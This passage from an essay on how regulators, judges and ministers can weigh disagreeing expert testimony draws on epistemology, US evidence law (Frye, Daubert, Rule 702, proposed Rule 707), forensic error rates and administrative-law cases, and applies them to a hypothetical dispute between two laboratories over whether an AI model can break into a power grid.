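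Financial interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The money may have distorted the findings, or companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising. Whatever the cause, if a sponsor's reports are almost always favourable, another favourable report is weak evidence and an unfavourable one is stronger evidence. If the developer paid for both tests, the regulator should give Birch's pass less weight and Ashdown's alarm more.

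A laboratory can also have a reason to find danger if its grants depend on public worry about AI, and Levy notes that many scientists' salaries depend on winning more grants. It is not always obvious which ties matter. For example, people dispute the independence of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to protect their funding, and in that case a third laboratory from the same field would probably exaggerate too.

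### What a clean record can show

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Even if a layperson couldn't judge an expert's past answers when they were given, some answers become easy to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A car owner who doesn't understand engines can tell that a repair has worked. Such questions have many possible wrong answers, so a series of right ones is unlikely to be luck.

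Verdicts on whether a model is dangerous are harder to check. There are only two possible answers, so an evaluator is more likely to be right by luck. If the regulator delays a model because of an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. If the regulator allows a dangerous model, years may pass before a capable attacker tries to use it. Levy describes a similar difficulty with mechanics, where new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

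Even an evaluator with a perfect record can have a substantial miss rate. Suppose Ashdown has tested 20 models, all of them dangerous, and caught every one. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of such a run would be (1 − m)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when m is about 14 percent. So at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the record cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 14 percent, or one dangerous model in seven. To lower that limit to 1 percent, Ashdown would have to catch about 300 dangerous models in a row.

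Actual records will usually be weaker than this. If only two of the 20 models were dangerous, the same calculation allows a miss rate of up to 78 percent, because the 18 correct passes are no evidence of how often Ashdown misses dangerous models. Some misses may also be unknown, since a dangerous model that Ashdown passed may not have hurt anyone yet. A regulator could get better evidence by secretly including models known to have the capability among those it sends to the laboratory. It would need a lot of them, and they would have to resemble the models it is worried about.

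Relying on short records can also make experts less accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, and all of them could see how accurate everyone's past predictions had been. When the scientists also gave weight to the opinions of those with the best records, the group became less accurate than when each worked alone. The early leaders had been partly lucky, but the others moved towards their opinions, and once everybody predicted nearly the same thing, the records could no longer show who was best. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st toss before using the records. Unlike a regulator choosing from outside, these scientists were learning from one another. But evaluators also borrow each other's methods, and a regulator with only a handful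 of past verdicts is relying on records as short as the early ones in the simulation, which partly reflected luck.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

Scott Brewer argues in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that non-experts cannot choose rationally between scientific experts. He is writing about judges and juries, who must decide between experts who disagree without the training to tell who is right. They fall back on signs such as credentials and manner, which may be equal on both sides or have little to do with the truth. Brewer concludes that their choice is arbitrary, even if it is correct, and that nobody should lose a case on an arbitrary basis. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, explains that Brewer reads the US Constitution's guarantee of due process as requiring "intellectual due process", which means that those who decide must be competent to interpret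 and apply expert testimony rationally.

Dillon shows how hard the task is with an invented patient, Bob, a smoker with lung cancer who blames industrial chemicals he handled at work. Most scientists doubt that these chemicals cause lung cancer in humans. But two tenured professors of medicine, both nationally recognised for their work on the chemicals, find the claim plausible and cite studies of mice and of human populations. Dillon then adds two equally qualified doctors who have read the same studies and disagree with the professors. A juror cannot then decide whom to believe from credentials or the existence of supporting studies.

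Levy is similarly sceptical. He goes through Goldman's five tests and argues that people need expertise to apply any of them. Independence is his best example. All scientists depend on colleagues, as Hardwig's physicists did, but the healthy amount of dependence varies by field, and only people who know a field well can tell when there is too much. A critic can therefore dismiss almost any consensus as groupthink, and an outsider cannot tell whether the critic is right. The regulator would face the same difficulty in deciding whether Ashdown and Birch had too much in common, because it would have to know which features of a test affect the result.

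Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question in someone else's field, as when a specialist in viral evolution judges whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Levy argues that a layperson who uses Goldman's tests to settle a dispute between experts does much the same thing with even less knowledge. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise argues that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree.

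Levy accepts that laypeople gain knowledge from experts, and that they use tests like Goldman's when they do. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo support the second point by comparing Goldman's list with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's account of how people ordinarily judge what others tell them. They find close parallels, such as attention to past performance and to the majority's view. But Levy thinks the tests only extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones. Those who start by trusting the wrong institutions can check credentials carefully and still end up with the wrong expert.

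Brewer's conclusion is too strong if it covers every choice a non-expert makes. A choice is arbitrary when its grounds have no bearing on the truth, as with a coin toss. If Birch refuses to show anyone its logs and Ashdown publishes them, the regulator has a reason to prefer Ashdown, though not a conclusive one. If the two laboratories match on everything the regulator can check, as Dillon's doctors do, Brewer is right that choosing between them would be arbitrary.

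### How much lay judgement survives

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is much more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she sets out four criteria for laypeople to use in deciding which scientists to believe. She claims that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply them to global warming.

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people from laypersons, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field concerned.
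- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data and a history of misleading statements.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** Responsible experts share their data, submit their work to other experts for review and answer objections. She imagines someone who denies evolution and says that there are no fossils linking one species to another. A fossil expert describes a whole series of them leading to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that this is no answer.
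- **Consensus.** Laypeople should suspend judgement until trustworthy experts largely agree, and then accept their view even if a few still dissent.

Her criterion of consensus helps little in the release case. Climate scientists have studied warming for decades and published thousands of papers, whereas the regulator has two reports on a new model. If it follows her advice and waits for agreement, it is in effect deciding to delay the release. The ranking of expertise doesn't help much either if both laboratories employ experienced researchers.

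The criteria of honesty and responsibility work better, partly because a regulator can do more than search the web. With suitable legal powers, it can demand contracts, test logs and written replies to objections, and count a refusal against the laboratory. Levy says that if a test of expertise could settle a lasting dispute, people would already have used it. That is a good reason for pessimism about old disputes such as the one over climate change, in which well-funded campaigners have had years to imitate real expertise. It applies much less to a two-week-old disagreement in which nobody has yet asked to see the logs.

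His main point still holds, because someone has to understand the logs once they arrive. Dillon proposes a permanent office of scientists within the American federal courts, to give the courts expertise that individual judges lack. A regulator could hire such scientists too, though it couldn't check all their work and so would still be trusting them, as Levy says. But it could choose them before any dispute arose, and they would have no stake in defending either report. Levy recommends changing the signs of trustworthiness so that they match reliability better, much as trade associations once helped buyers who could no longer judge sellers by personal reputation. A regulator can do some of this itself, for example by refusing to consider reports from laboratories that won't disclose who paid them.

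These checks are better at ruling out a bad evaluator than at choosing between two good ones. If Ashdown and Birch both pass, the regulator can combine their reports, as in the last row of the table, and check whether a 24 percent chance of danger exceeds its decision threshold. If that figure is too close to the threshold to decide, or if the regulator doesn't know the miss rates, it can order a test of the disputed point by adding the missing protections to Ashdown's grid and giving the model a whole night on Birch's. Before the test, it should ask both laboratories to write down which results would change their minds.

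## What have courts asked of judges who cannot judge the science?

In an American jury trial, a judge who usually has no scientific training decides which experts the jury may hear, and the jury then decides whom to believe. Over the past century, courts have given judges two instructions for making this decision. The older is to ask whether experts in the field accept a method, and the newer is to assess the method's reliability.

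### What the field accepts

James Frye's lawyers wanted the jury at his murder trial to hear from a psychologist who had given him an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in 1923 an appeal court in Washington upheld the refusal. The appeal judges wrote in *Frye v. United States* that the basis of an expert's testimony must "have gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". They found that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted the test.

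A judge can apply this rule without knowing any physiology. Like Goldman's layperson, the judge looks at whether other experts agree. *Blinded by Science* (Beecher-Monas 1998), a law professor's critique of how judges handle experts, collects several complaints about the rule. Some judges did little more than "count noses". It was often unclear whether experts had to accept the underlying theory, the technique or the conclusion in the case at hand. A belief can also become accepted because people have held it for a long time, even if no one has examined it carefully. The most controversial feature was that judges could leave to outsiders a decision that was the judges' own responsibility.

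### Whether the method is reliable

In the 1980s, two families sued Merrell Dow, claiming that its morning sickness drug, Bendectin, had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts rejected the families' experts under the Frye rule, which requires an expert's methods to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence do not require general acceptance. Instead, the trial judge must ensure that an expert's testimony is relevant and rests on a reliable foundation.

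The justices suggested five questions for judges to consider, none of them decisive:

- Can people test the theory or technique, and have they done so?
- Have other experts reviewed it and has a journal published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Do experts in the field generally accept it?

Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would force judges "to become amateur scientists". *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes Judge Alex Kozinski, who complained when the case went back to the appeal court that judges "largely untrained in science" now had to resolve disputes among well-credentialed scientists. His court still rejected the families' experts.

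Two later cases completed the new approach. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who smoked blamed chemicals at work for his lung cancer, much like Dillon's invented patient. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a trial judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. It also told appeal courts to overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion, so two judges can rule in opposite ways on the same science and both rulings can stand.

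In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert had decided that a burst tyre was defective, mainly by looking at it and feeling it. The Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to all experts, including those who rely on experience rather than science, and let judges decide which of the five questions suit a particular kind of expertise. *Daubert* and its successors bind only the federal courts, and some states have kept a version of *Frye*.

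Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Many courts had been admitting testimony and leaving doubts about these requirements to the jury, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A 2023 amendment therefore states that the party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement.

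### Can judges do it?

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the Daubert questions. The first part was a structured telephone interview (71 percent response rate), and the second could be answered by telephone or post (81 percent). The judges overwhelmingly supported the duty to screen experts, but only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and only 4 percent of error rates. They gave general acceptance more weight than the other questions. Research on published opinions after Daubert similarly suggested that judges scrutinised experts more actively but still relied mostly on what the field accepted.

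The figure for error rates is more worrying than the one for falsifiability. Judges who can't explain falsifiability can still ask whether anyone has tested a method, but they can't use an error rate without understanding what it means. The survey may understate how well judges do in court, where they have written arguments from both sides and time to read them.

The psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave judges a task closer to a real ruling. As Kovera explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a social psychologist planned to testify about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the study. Others read about a version with one flaw: it lacked a control group, it had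 a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the outcome.

| Version of the study | Judges who would admit the testimony |
|---|---|
| Sound | 17% |
| No control group | 11% |
| Confound | 17% |
| Possible experimenter bias | 24% |

The judges were no more likely to admit the sound study than the flawed ones. More than four in five of those who read about the sound study would have excluded it.

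Nobody pointed out the flaws to these judges, as an opposing lawyer might in court. But lawyers may not help much, because Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that they were similarly unable to identify flawed research. An opposing expert may not help jurors spot it either. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, found that hearing one made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, whether or not the research behind it was flawed.

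None of these experiments put a judge through a full hearing, with days to question the experts. Beecher-Monas, who has a degree in anatomy as well as law, thinks judges can assess the science. She points to courts that took Daubert seriously and excluded hair and voice comparisons that other courts had long admitted. In her view, many judges were avoiding the science, particularly in criminal cases.

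### Fingerprints, bullets and bite marks

In 2008 a firearms examiner wanted to testify before Judge Jed Rakoff in New York that shell casings from a crime scene matched a gun found under the defendant's bed. As Skene (2018) retells it in *Up to the Courts*, Rakoff asked for the method's error rate, and the examiner said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". But juries may have convicted those defendants because they believed him, so the convictions don't show that his matches were correct.

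Forensic comparison means judging whether two samples, such as two fingerprints or two bite marks, come from the same source. Courts admitted many of these methods for decades. Beecher-Monas wrote in 1998 that hair, bite mark, voice, handwriting and even fingerprint comparison had entered the courts with almost no demonstration of a scientific basis. The Frye rule made admission easy if the judge defined the relevant field as the people who made such comparisons for a living. Daubert should have made it harder, but some judges avoided its requirements. In 1995 a federal judge in New York decided that handwriting comparison could not meet the Daubert standard, but admitted it anyway as a skill rather than a science. *Kumho Tire* later ruled out that approach, though it still let judges accept experience as a basis for expertise.

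In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies found that many forensic methods lacked adequate scientific support. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) insisted on measured error rates. It distinguished whether a method can give accurate results at all from whether examiners apply it accurately in practice, two questions that people tend to confuse when an examiner is confident. According to Skene, thousands of studies supported the analysis of DNA from a single person, perhaps a dozen supported fingerprint comparison, and none supported bite mark analysis.

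PCAST accepted that fingerprint comparison works, but warned that examiners might wrongly report a match as often as once in 306 comparisons according to one study, or once in 18 according to another. A judge who knows nothing about fingerprints can see why the difference matters. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10 percent chance that a print is the defendant's, and the examiner always recognises a true match. A reported match then raises the chance to 97 percent if the examiner wrongly matches one in 306 of other people's prints, but only to 67 percent if the examiner wrongly matches one in 18.

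Skene argues that error studies bring jurors back into the process. Jurors can't observe an examiner's thinking, and cross-examination is unlikely to expose a mistake that depends on the examiner's trained eye. But jurors can understand how often examiners have been wrong in tests where someone else knew the right answer.

Many forensic scientists rejected the PCAST report, complaining that the council had no active forensic scientists. Some argued that training and long experience are enough to show that an examiner's judgement is reliable. Skene answers by comparing the examiner with a car mechanic. A mechanic who wrongly blames the fuel pump will replace it and find that the car still won't start. A fingerprint examiner seldom gets such a correction, so years of practice may produce confidence without accuracy. An evaluator who passes AI models seldom gets one either, and so faces the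 same risk.

The courts mostly kept admitting the methods, but some judges limited what examiners could say. Examiners could describe similarities between two prints or casings, but not how likely it was that different sources would look so similar. Critics object that this may mislead jurors, and they seem right, because a list of similarities sounds like a match to someone who doesn't know how common they are.

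Some later restrictions went further. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a trial judge should not have let a firearms examiner testify without caveats that bullets came from a particular gun. According to the official note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702, forensic experts should also avoid claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective and could therefore be wrong.

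Progress in measuring error in everyday casework has been slow. The best way is to slip samples with known answers into an examiner's normal work, and Skene describes promising results from a few laboratories that tried it. But these tests are hard to keep secret, because the paperwork often reveals where a sample came from and examiners in many laboratories can talk to the investigators. Those conversations can also bias real casework, because an examiner who knows the police already have a suspect may see a match more readily.

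### Teach the jury or have it defer?

Frye and Daubert both concern what expert testimony a judge should let the jury hear. In *The Common Law Theory of Experts*, Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller (1993) distinguished two roles for the expert who testifies. An expert can educate jurors, explaining enough for them to reach their own conclusion, or can ask them to defer. Allen and Miller favoured education because jurors are supposed to reach a verdict by understanding the evidence, and if they simply adopt an expert's conclusion, the expert has decided part of the case.

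Education takes more time than a trial allows, and there may be too much to learn. Learned Hand, later a famous judge, asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between two statements that both rested on experience they lacked. He wanted neutral experts to advise them. However, jurors can avoid complete deference without learning a whole science. They can trust an expert's measurements and still understand why a study without a control group proves little, just as Hardwig's physicists relied on one another's data while reasoning about the result.

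In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes that jurors decide whether the relevant expert community believes that a chemical causes cancer, rather than whether it does. Expert witnesses would report what their community thinks. Under Frye, the judge decides whether a method is accepted before the jury hears about it, whereas Cheng would have jurors decide whether the community accepts the conclusion. The judge would no longer screen experts for reliability. Like Brewer, Cheng doubts that laypeople can assess the science, but he thinks they can find out what a community believes.

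One difficulty is that the community may have no view. If nobody has studied whether a certain dose of a chemical harms people, the side that has to prove its case would presumably lose, even if its evidence was better. A second difficulty is deciding who belongs to the community. In 2008, most firearms examiners would probably have said their method was reliable, whereas most statisticians might not have. The critics of PCAST were arguing about who belongs when they complained that it had no active forensic scientists.

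A community can also be wrong. Cheng's defenders can reply that jurors judging the science for themselves would be wrong more often, and the studies of judges and lawyers provide some support for that reply. But the history of forensic comparison is a reason not to rely on a community that has never had to measure its errors. If Rakoff had needed to know only what firearms examiners believed, he would have had no reason to ask for an error rate. Cheng's rule seems most useful where many independent researchers have studied a question for years, as they have with smoking and lung cancer. It is much less useful for a test that a few laboratories developed recently.

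### Evidence from a machine

Neither education nor deference to a witness works well when the expert opinion comes from a computer program and the witness presenting it cannot explain it. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button". If an expert relies on such a program, Rule 702 applies to the expert. The rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies, so a party might avoid its reliability test by not calling one.

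The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to the program's output. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always have to provide an expert. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal and kept working on a new draft. That draft covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

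The rule is still a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Bellin, another law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead use the rule against hearsay. That rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend it to what an AI system told them. The existing exceptions would then help judges decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee doubted that this would work, because hearsay law's remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine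 a program.

Some systems are too complex for even their makers to explain. Judge Sullivan, a member of the committee, said in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* that this "doesn't mean it's not reliable", but that such a system falls outside the usual Daubert analysis. Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges should exclude unexplainable output in most cases, but the party offering it may call an expert to explain how the system learned and show, for example through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes. Mathematicians had a similar reason to believe Ramanujan, because they could check his solutions even when he had no proofs.

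### What regulators can borrow

A regulator can adopt the burden of proof in Rule 702 almost unchanged, if its statute allows. In the release case, the developer would have to persuade the regulator that the evaluation was reliable, and the regulator would not have to prove it faulty. The questions for judges in the draft note to Rule 707 are also good questions for evaluators: whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether someone else could reproduce or audit the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. For the release case, that means asking how closely the practice grid resembles a real one and whether a second laboratory could repeat the break-ins from the logs.

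The regulator should also ask Rakoff's question about the error rate, especially the miss rate. If the evaluator replies that no model it passed has ever caused a blackout, it is giving much the same answer as the firearms examiner. A better answer would give the number of models the evaluator has tested that were known to have the capability, and how many of those it missed.

Excluding weak evidence makes less sense for a regulator than for a court. Judges keep weak testimony from jurors because jurors may give it too much weight. A regulator that reads the report itself can usually give a weak report little weight, and may learn something from it. If Ashdown's practice grid lacks some of the protections that real grids have, its alarm still shows that the model can break into a less protected grid.

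Judges also depend largely on the evidence that the two sides bring. They can appoint their own experts but seldom do, and they must decide the case even if nobody has done the right study. A regulator can hire engineers, commission another test, allow a limited release while it waits, and reconsider later. It therefore has less excuse than a judge for relying on a finding that nobody on its staff can question. How much of this the law requires of officials is a separate matter, because courts apply different rules when they review an official's decision than when they hear a witness.

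In court, an opponent has a reason to attack the evidence, an advantage that regulators often lack. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), as Furman describes it, the Supreme Court held that an expert may not pass on to the jury another analyst's testimonial statements about a drug test, because the defendant has a right to confront the analyst. The expert resembles Lackey's oncologist, who can repeat a colleague's diagnosis but can't answer questions about it. In the release case, the developer wants the model to pass, the evaluator may want more work from the developer, and the people who depend on the grid aren't there. A regulator can make up for this by assigning one of its engineers, or a rival laboratory, to argue against the pass and question the people who ran the test.

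A regulator should require a measured miss rate before it gets used to relying on a test. Courts found it hard to abandon forensic methods that had become part of ordinary prosecutions. A regulator that accepts a test without a measured miss rate this year may find it harder to refuse the same test next year, when developers have built their release plans around it.

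## What must an official know before a decision is lawful?

A judge who reviews an official's decision decides whether the official acted as the law requires, while a trial judge applying *Daubert* decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Being right about the science is neither necessary nor sufficient for the official to have acted lawfully.

A department may know things that the person deciding does not. Suppose a minister decides the release case. An engineer in the department has read Birch's full report and noticed that the testing software crashed in a third of the attempts. The minister gets a one-page note recording that the model passed, and signs the approval. Courts in the United States, Australia, England and the European Union would treat this gap differently.

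### "The one who decides must hear"

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. An Assistant Secretary had heard the argument but took no part in the decision.

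The statute required a "full hearing", and in 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the agencies had not had one if their allegation was true. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Congress had given the power to the Secretary, not the department, so one official could not examine the evidence while another made the findings. Hughes explained that courts treat an official's findings as conclusive because they assume that the official has considered the evidence and honestly drawn a conclusion from it.

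The Secretary had to "consider and appraise" the evidence himself, but he did not have to attend the hearing. An examiner could take the evidence, "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing. The case went back to the trial court to establish what the Secretary had done.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1937), two of the three judges in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri thought the Secretary of Agriculture had done enough to make his order lawful. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of exhibits. The Secretary had read parts of it to get the general idea, read the agencies' written arguments at home, and discussed 180 proposed findings with his staff. He changed a few of the rates and signed the findings. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions" to his staff's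 findings. Judge Otis admitted that the judges had not read all the testimony either, and predicted that the Supreme Court justices would not. Judge Van Valkenburgh dissented, calling the Secretary's examination "casual and perfunctory in the extreme".

The agencies' lawyers argued that staff who sift evidence must present both sides of each disputed point, so that the Secretary can choose between them. Otis replied that sifting is meant to extract "the pure gold of truth", and that the agencies had been free to summarise their own side in their briefs. On his reading, the staff could settle every disputed fact and the Secretary would only have to agree. The lawyers' reading leaves the Secretary more to decide, and it seems safer in the release case, where a minister given only the staff's conclusion might never learn that Ashdown and Birch disagreed.

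When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the justices assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough, but they still struck down his order. The officials who wrote the findings had also conducted the case against the agencies, and had discussed the findings privately with the Secretary. The agencies first saw the findings when the order arrived. When the justices later refused the government's request for a rehearing, they described the fault differently. They said the Secretary had failed to make the findings from his own consideration of the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier assumption.

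The Secretary later issued a new order, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him in court about how he had studied the record and why he had disregarded a memorandum from an official who favoured the agencies on some points. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. Nobody may question judges about how they reached a judgment, and Justice Frankfurter thought officials were entitled to the same respect. The Court later allowed exceptions, mainly where there are strong signs of bad faith.

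The 1941 ruling makes the 1936 duty hard to enforce, because the best witness to what an official considered is usually that official. The duty is also narrower than Hughes's phrase suggests. He was describing trial-like proceedings, which he distinguished from "ordinary administration". A decision to release an AI model would probably count as ordinary administration unless Congress required a formal hearing.

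### Judging the reasons instead of the mind

For most technical decisions, American judges look at what the agency wrote. The Supreme Court decided two such cases in June 1983, one against the agency and one for it.

The first concerned crash protection. In 1977 the federal traffic safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. It expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, most of which people could detach and leave detached. The agency decided that it could no longer predict enough benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew the requirement.

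In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court found that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily in withdrawing a rule that required automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars. The agency was concerned that people would detach the belts. The Court reasoned that the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but the agency did not discuss that option when it explained the withdrawal. The justices required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" and refused to consider reasons that lawyers supplied afterwards.

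The agency's defenders argued that "substantial uncertainty" about the benefits justified its decision. The justices accepted that officials often have to act before the evidence is complete, but said that reciting those words did not explain the decision. An agency must discuss the evidence it has and normally must say why it is deciding before looking for more. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. The agency doubted that this would hold nationally, because the cars in the surveys would not start with the belt unfastened and their buyers were not typical. The justices left that judgement to the agency. But a bare majority thought it had overlooked the effect of inertia, since an automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it. The other four justices found the agency's explanation adequate on this point.

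A regulator that delayed a model because of "substantial uncertainty" would face similar objections. It would have to discuss what Ashdown and Birch found and explain why it was not waiting for a further test. If its rules already allowed release to a small group of users, it would also have to explain why it rejected that option.

In the second case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards, which decide on individual power plants, to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. The Commission admitted that this was uncertain, since water might enter the burial site and carry radioactive material out, and the evidence that a suitable site existed was only "tentative but favorable". It still barred the boards from considering the uncertainty. An appeal court held this unlawful, because a risk that the boards had to ignore could never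 affect a licence.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. The justices agreed that significant risks must be able to affect a decision. But the Commission had weighed this risk itself, disclosed it publicly and concluded that it was too small to change the outcome for any plant. Justice O'Connor noted that the zero was one entry in a table that deliberately overestimated other releases. She added that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

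The boards could lawfully act on a number stated without its uncertainty because the body above them had dealt with that uncertainty in public. A regulator could do the same by having a panel of specialists study a test's miss rate and publish a rule for using the result, which other staff would apply. This arrangement suits nuclear waste, because all the plants would send their waste to a common store, better than it suits AI models, where a miss rate measured on last year's models may be wrong for a new one.

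O'Connor's deference also has limits. The justices deferred to a prediction that the Commission had explained by discussing the main risks and referring readers to more detailed staff studies. The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but not their deference on questions of fact.

### When the summary leaves something out

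Australian judges have dealt more directly with ministers who read only a summary. The leading case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), arose from Aboriginal land claims in the Alligator Rivers region of northern Australia. A commissioner recommended that the minister grant land that included a uranium deposit found by the mining company Peko. The law required the minister to consider the commissioner's comments on the harm a grant would do to others. Those comments understated the harm to Peko because the commissioner was mistaken about where the deposit was.

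Peko was partly to blame because it had not disclosed the exact location at the inquiry. It later wrote to the government to correct the mistake. A new minister then took office, and the department's summary for him did not mention the correction. He decided to make the grant, and the High Court of Australia held that he had not considered the matter as the law required.

Chief Justice Gibbs accepted in *Peko-Wallsend* that nobody could expect a minister to read all the relevant papers. A minister may rely on a summary by officials, who may leave out a fact that is "insignificant or insubstantial". But if the summary omits a material fact that the law requires the minister to consider, a minister who relies entirely on it has not considered that fact. Justice Brennan similarly distinguished the minor details of a subject from the salient facts that give it its shape.

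The minister could not excuse his ignorance of Peko's letters, because they were available to him in the department. He also could not claim to have considered them merely because the department had them. This seems right, since the opposite rule would reward officials for keeping awkward facts from the minister.

In 2024 the High Court of Australia considered a minister who had refused to restore a man's visa after reading only the department's submission and a draft statement of reasons. The law required the minister to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what the man had written in his own defence. The judges held that a minister could do this through a summary if it was full and accurate. A minister who reads only the summary cannot tell whether it meets that condition, so someone else has to compare it with the original. If nobody in the department does, the comparison may not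 happen until the case reaches a judge.

Which facts are material depends on the statute. If it requires the minister to consider the danger a model poses, the crashes in Birch's test are very likely material, because they affect how much the pass shows about that danger. If it requires the minister to check only whether a registered laboratory has passed the model, the crashes may not be material.

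### What English ministers are taken to know

In 1936 the American government tried to defend the Secretary of Agriculture with an English case, *Local Government Board v Arlidge* (1915). The House of Lords ruled in that case that a board could decide a property owner's appeal through its officials, without telling him which of them had decided it or showing him the inspector's report. Hughes thought the case concerned a different sort of administration. English judges have since become more demanding about what a minister must find out.

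The modern duty to inquire comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. The Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the old plan, which he could do only if satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords held that he had no adequate basis for thinking so. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

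Judges have given decision-makers wide latitude over what counts as "reasonable steps". In 2014 they rejected a claim that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury King Richard III. They said that the decision-maker should mainly choose how much to investigate, and that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. *Tameside* would therefore not oblige a minister to order another test whenever one might be useful. It would help someone challenging a minister who approved a model because it passed an evaluation, without finding out what the evaluator had tested.

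English judges have been stricter about whose knowledge counts. In *National Association of Health Stores* (2005), health food shops challenged a ban on the herb kava-kava, which regulators had linked to liver damage. Officials had not told the minister about an expert whose research was favourable to the herb. The government argued that the minister knew whatever the department knew. Lord Justice Sedley, drawing on *Peko-Wallsend*, rejected this argument in the Court of Appeal because he thought it would turn the adviser into the decision-maker.

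The shops still lost, because the judges held that a minister must know only the matters the law requires the decision to take into account, which is much less than everything relevant. The detail about the expert was not important enough to be one of those matters. The rule that a department's knowledge is not the minister's therefore invalidates a decision only if the minister had to consider the missing fact.

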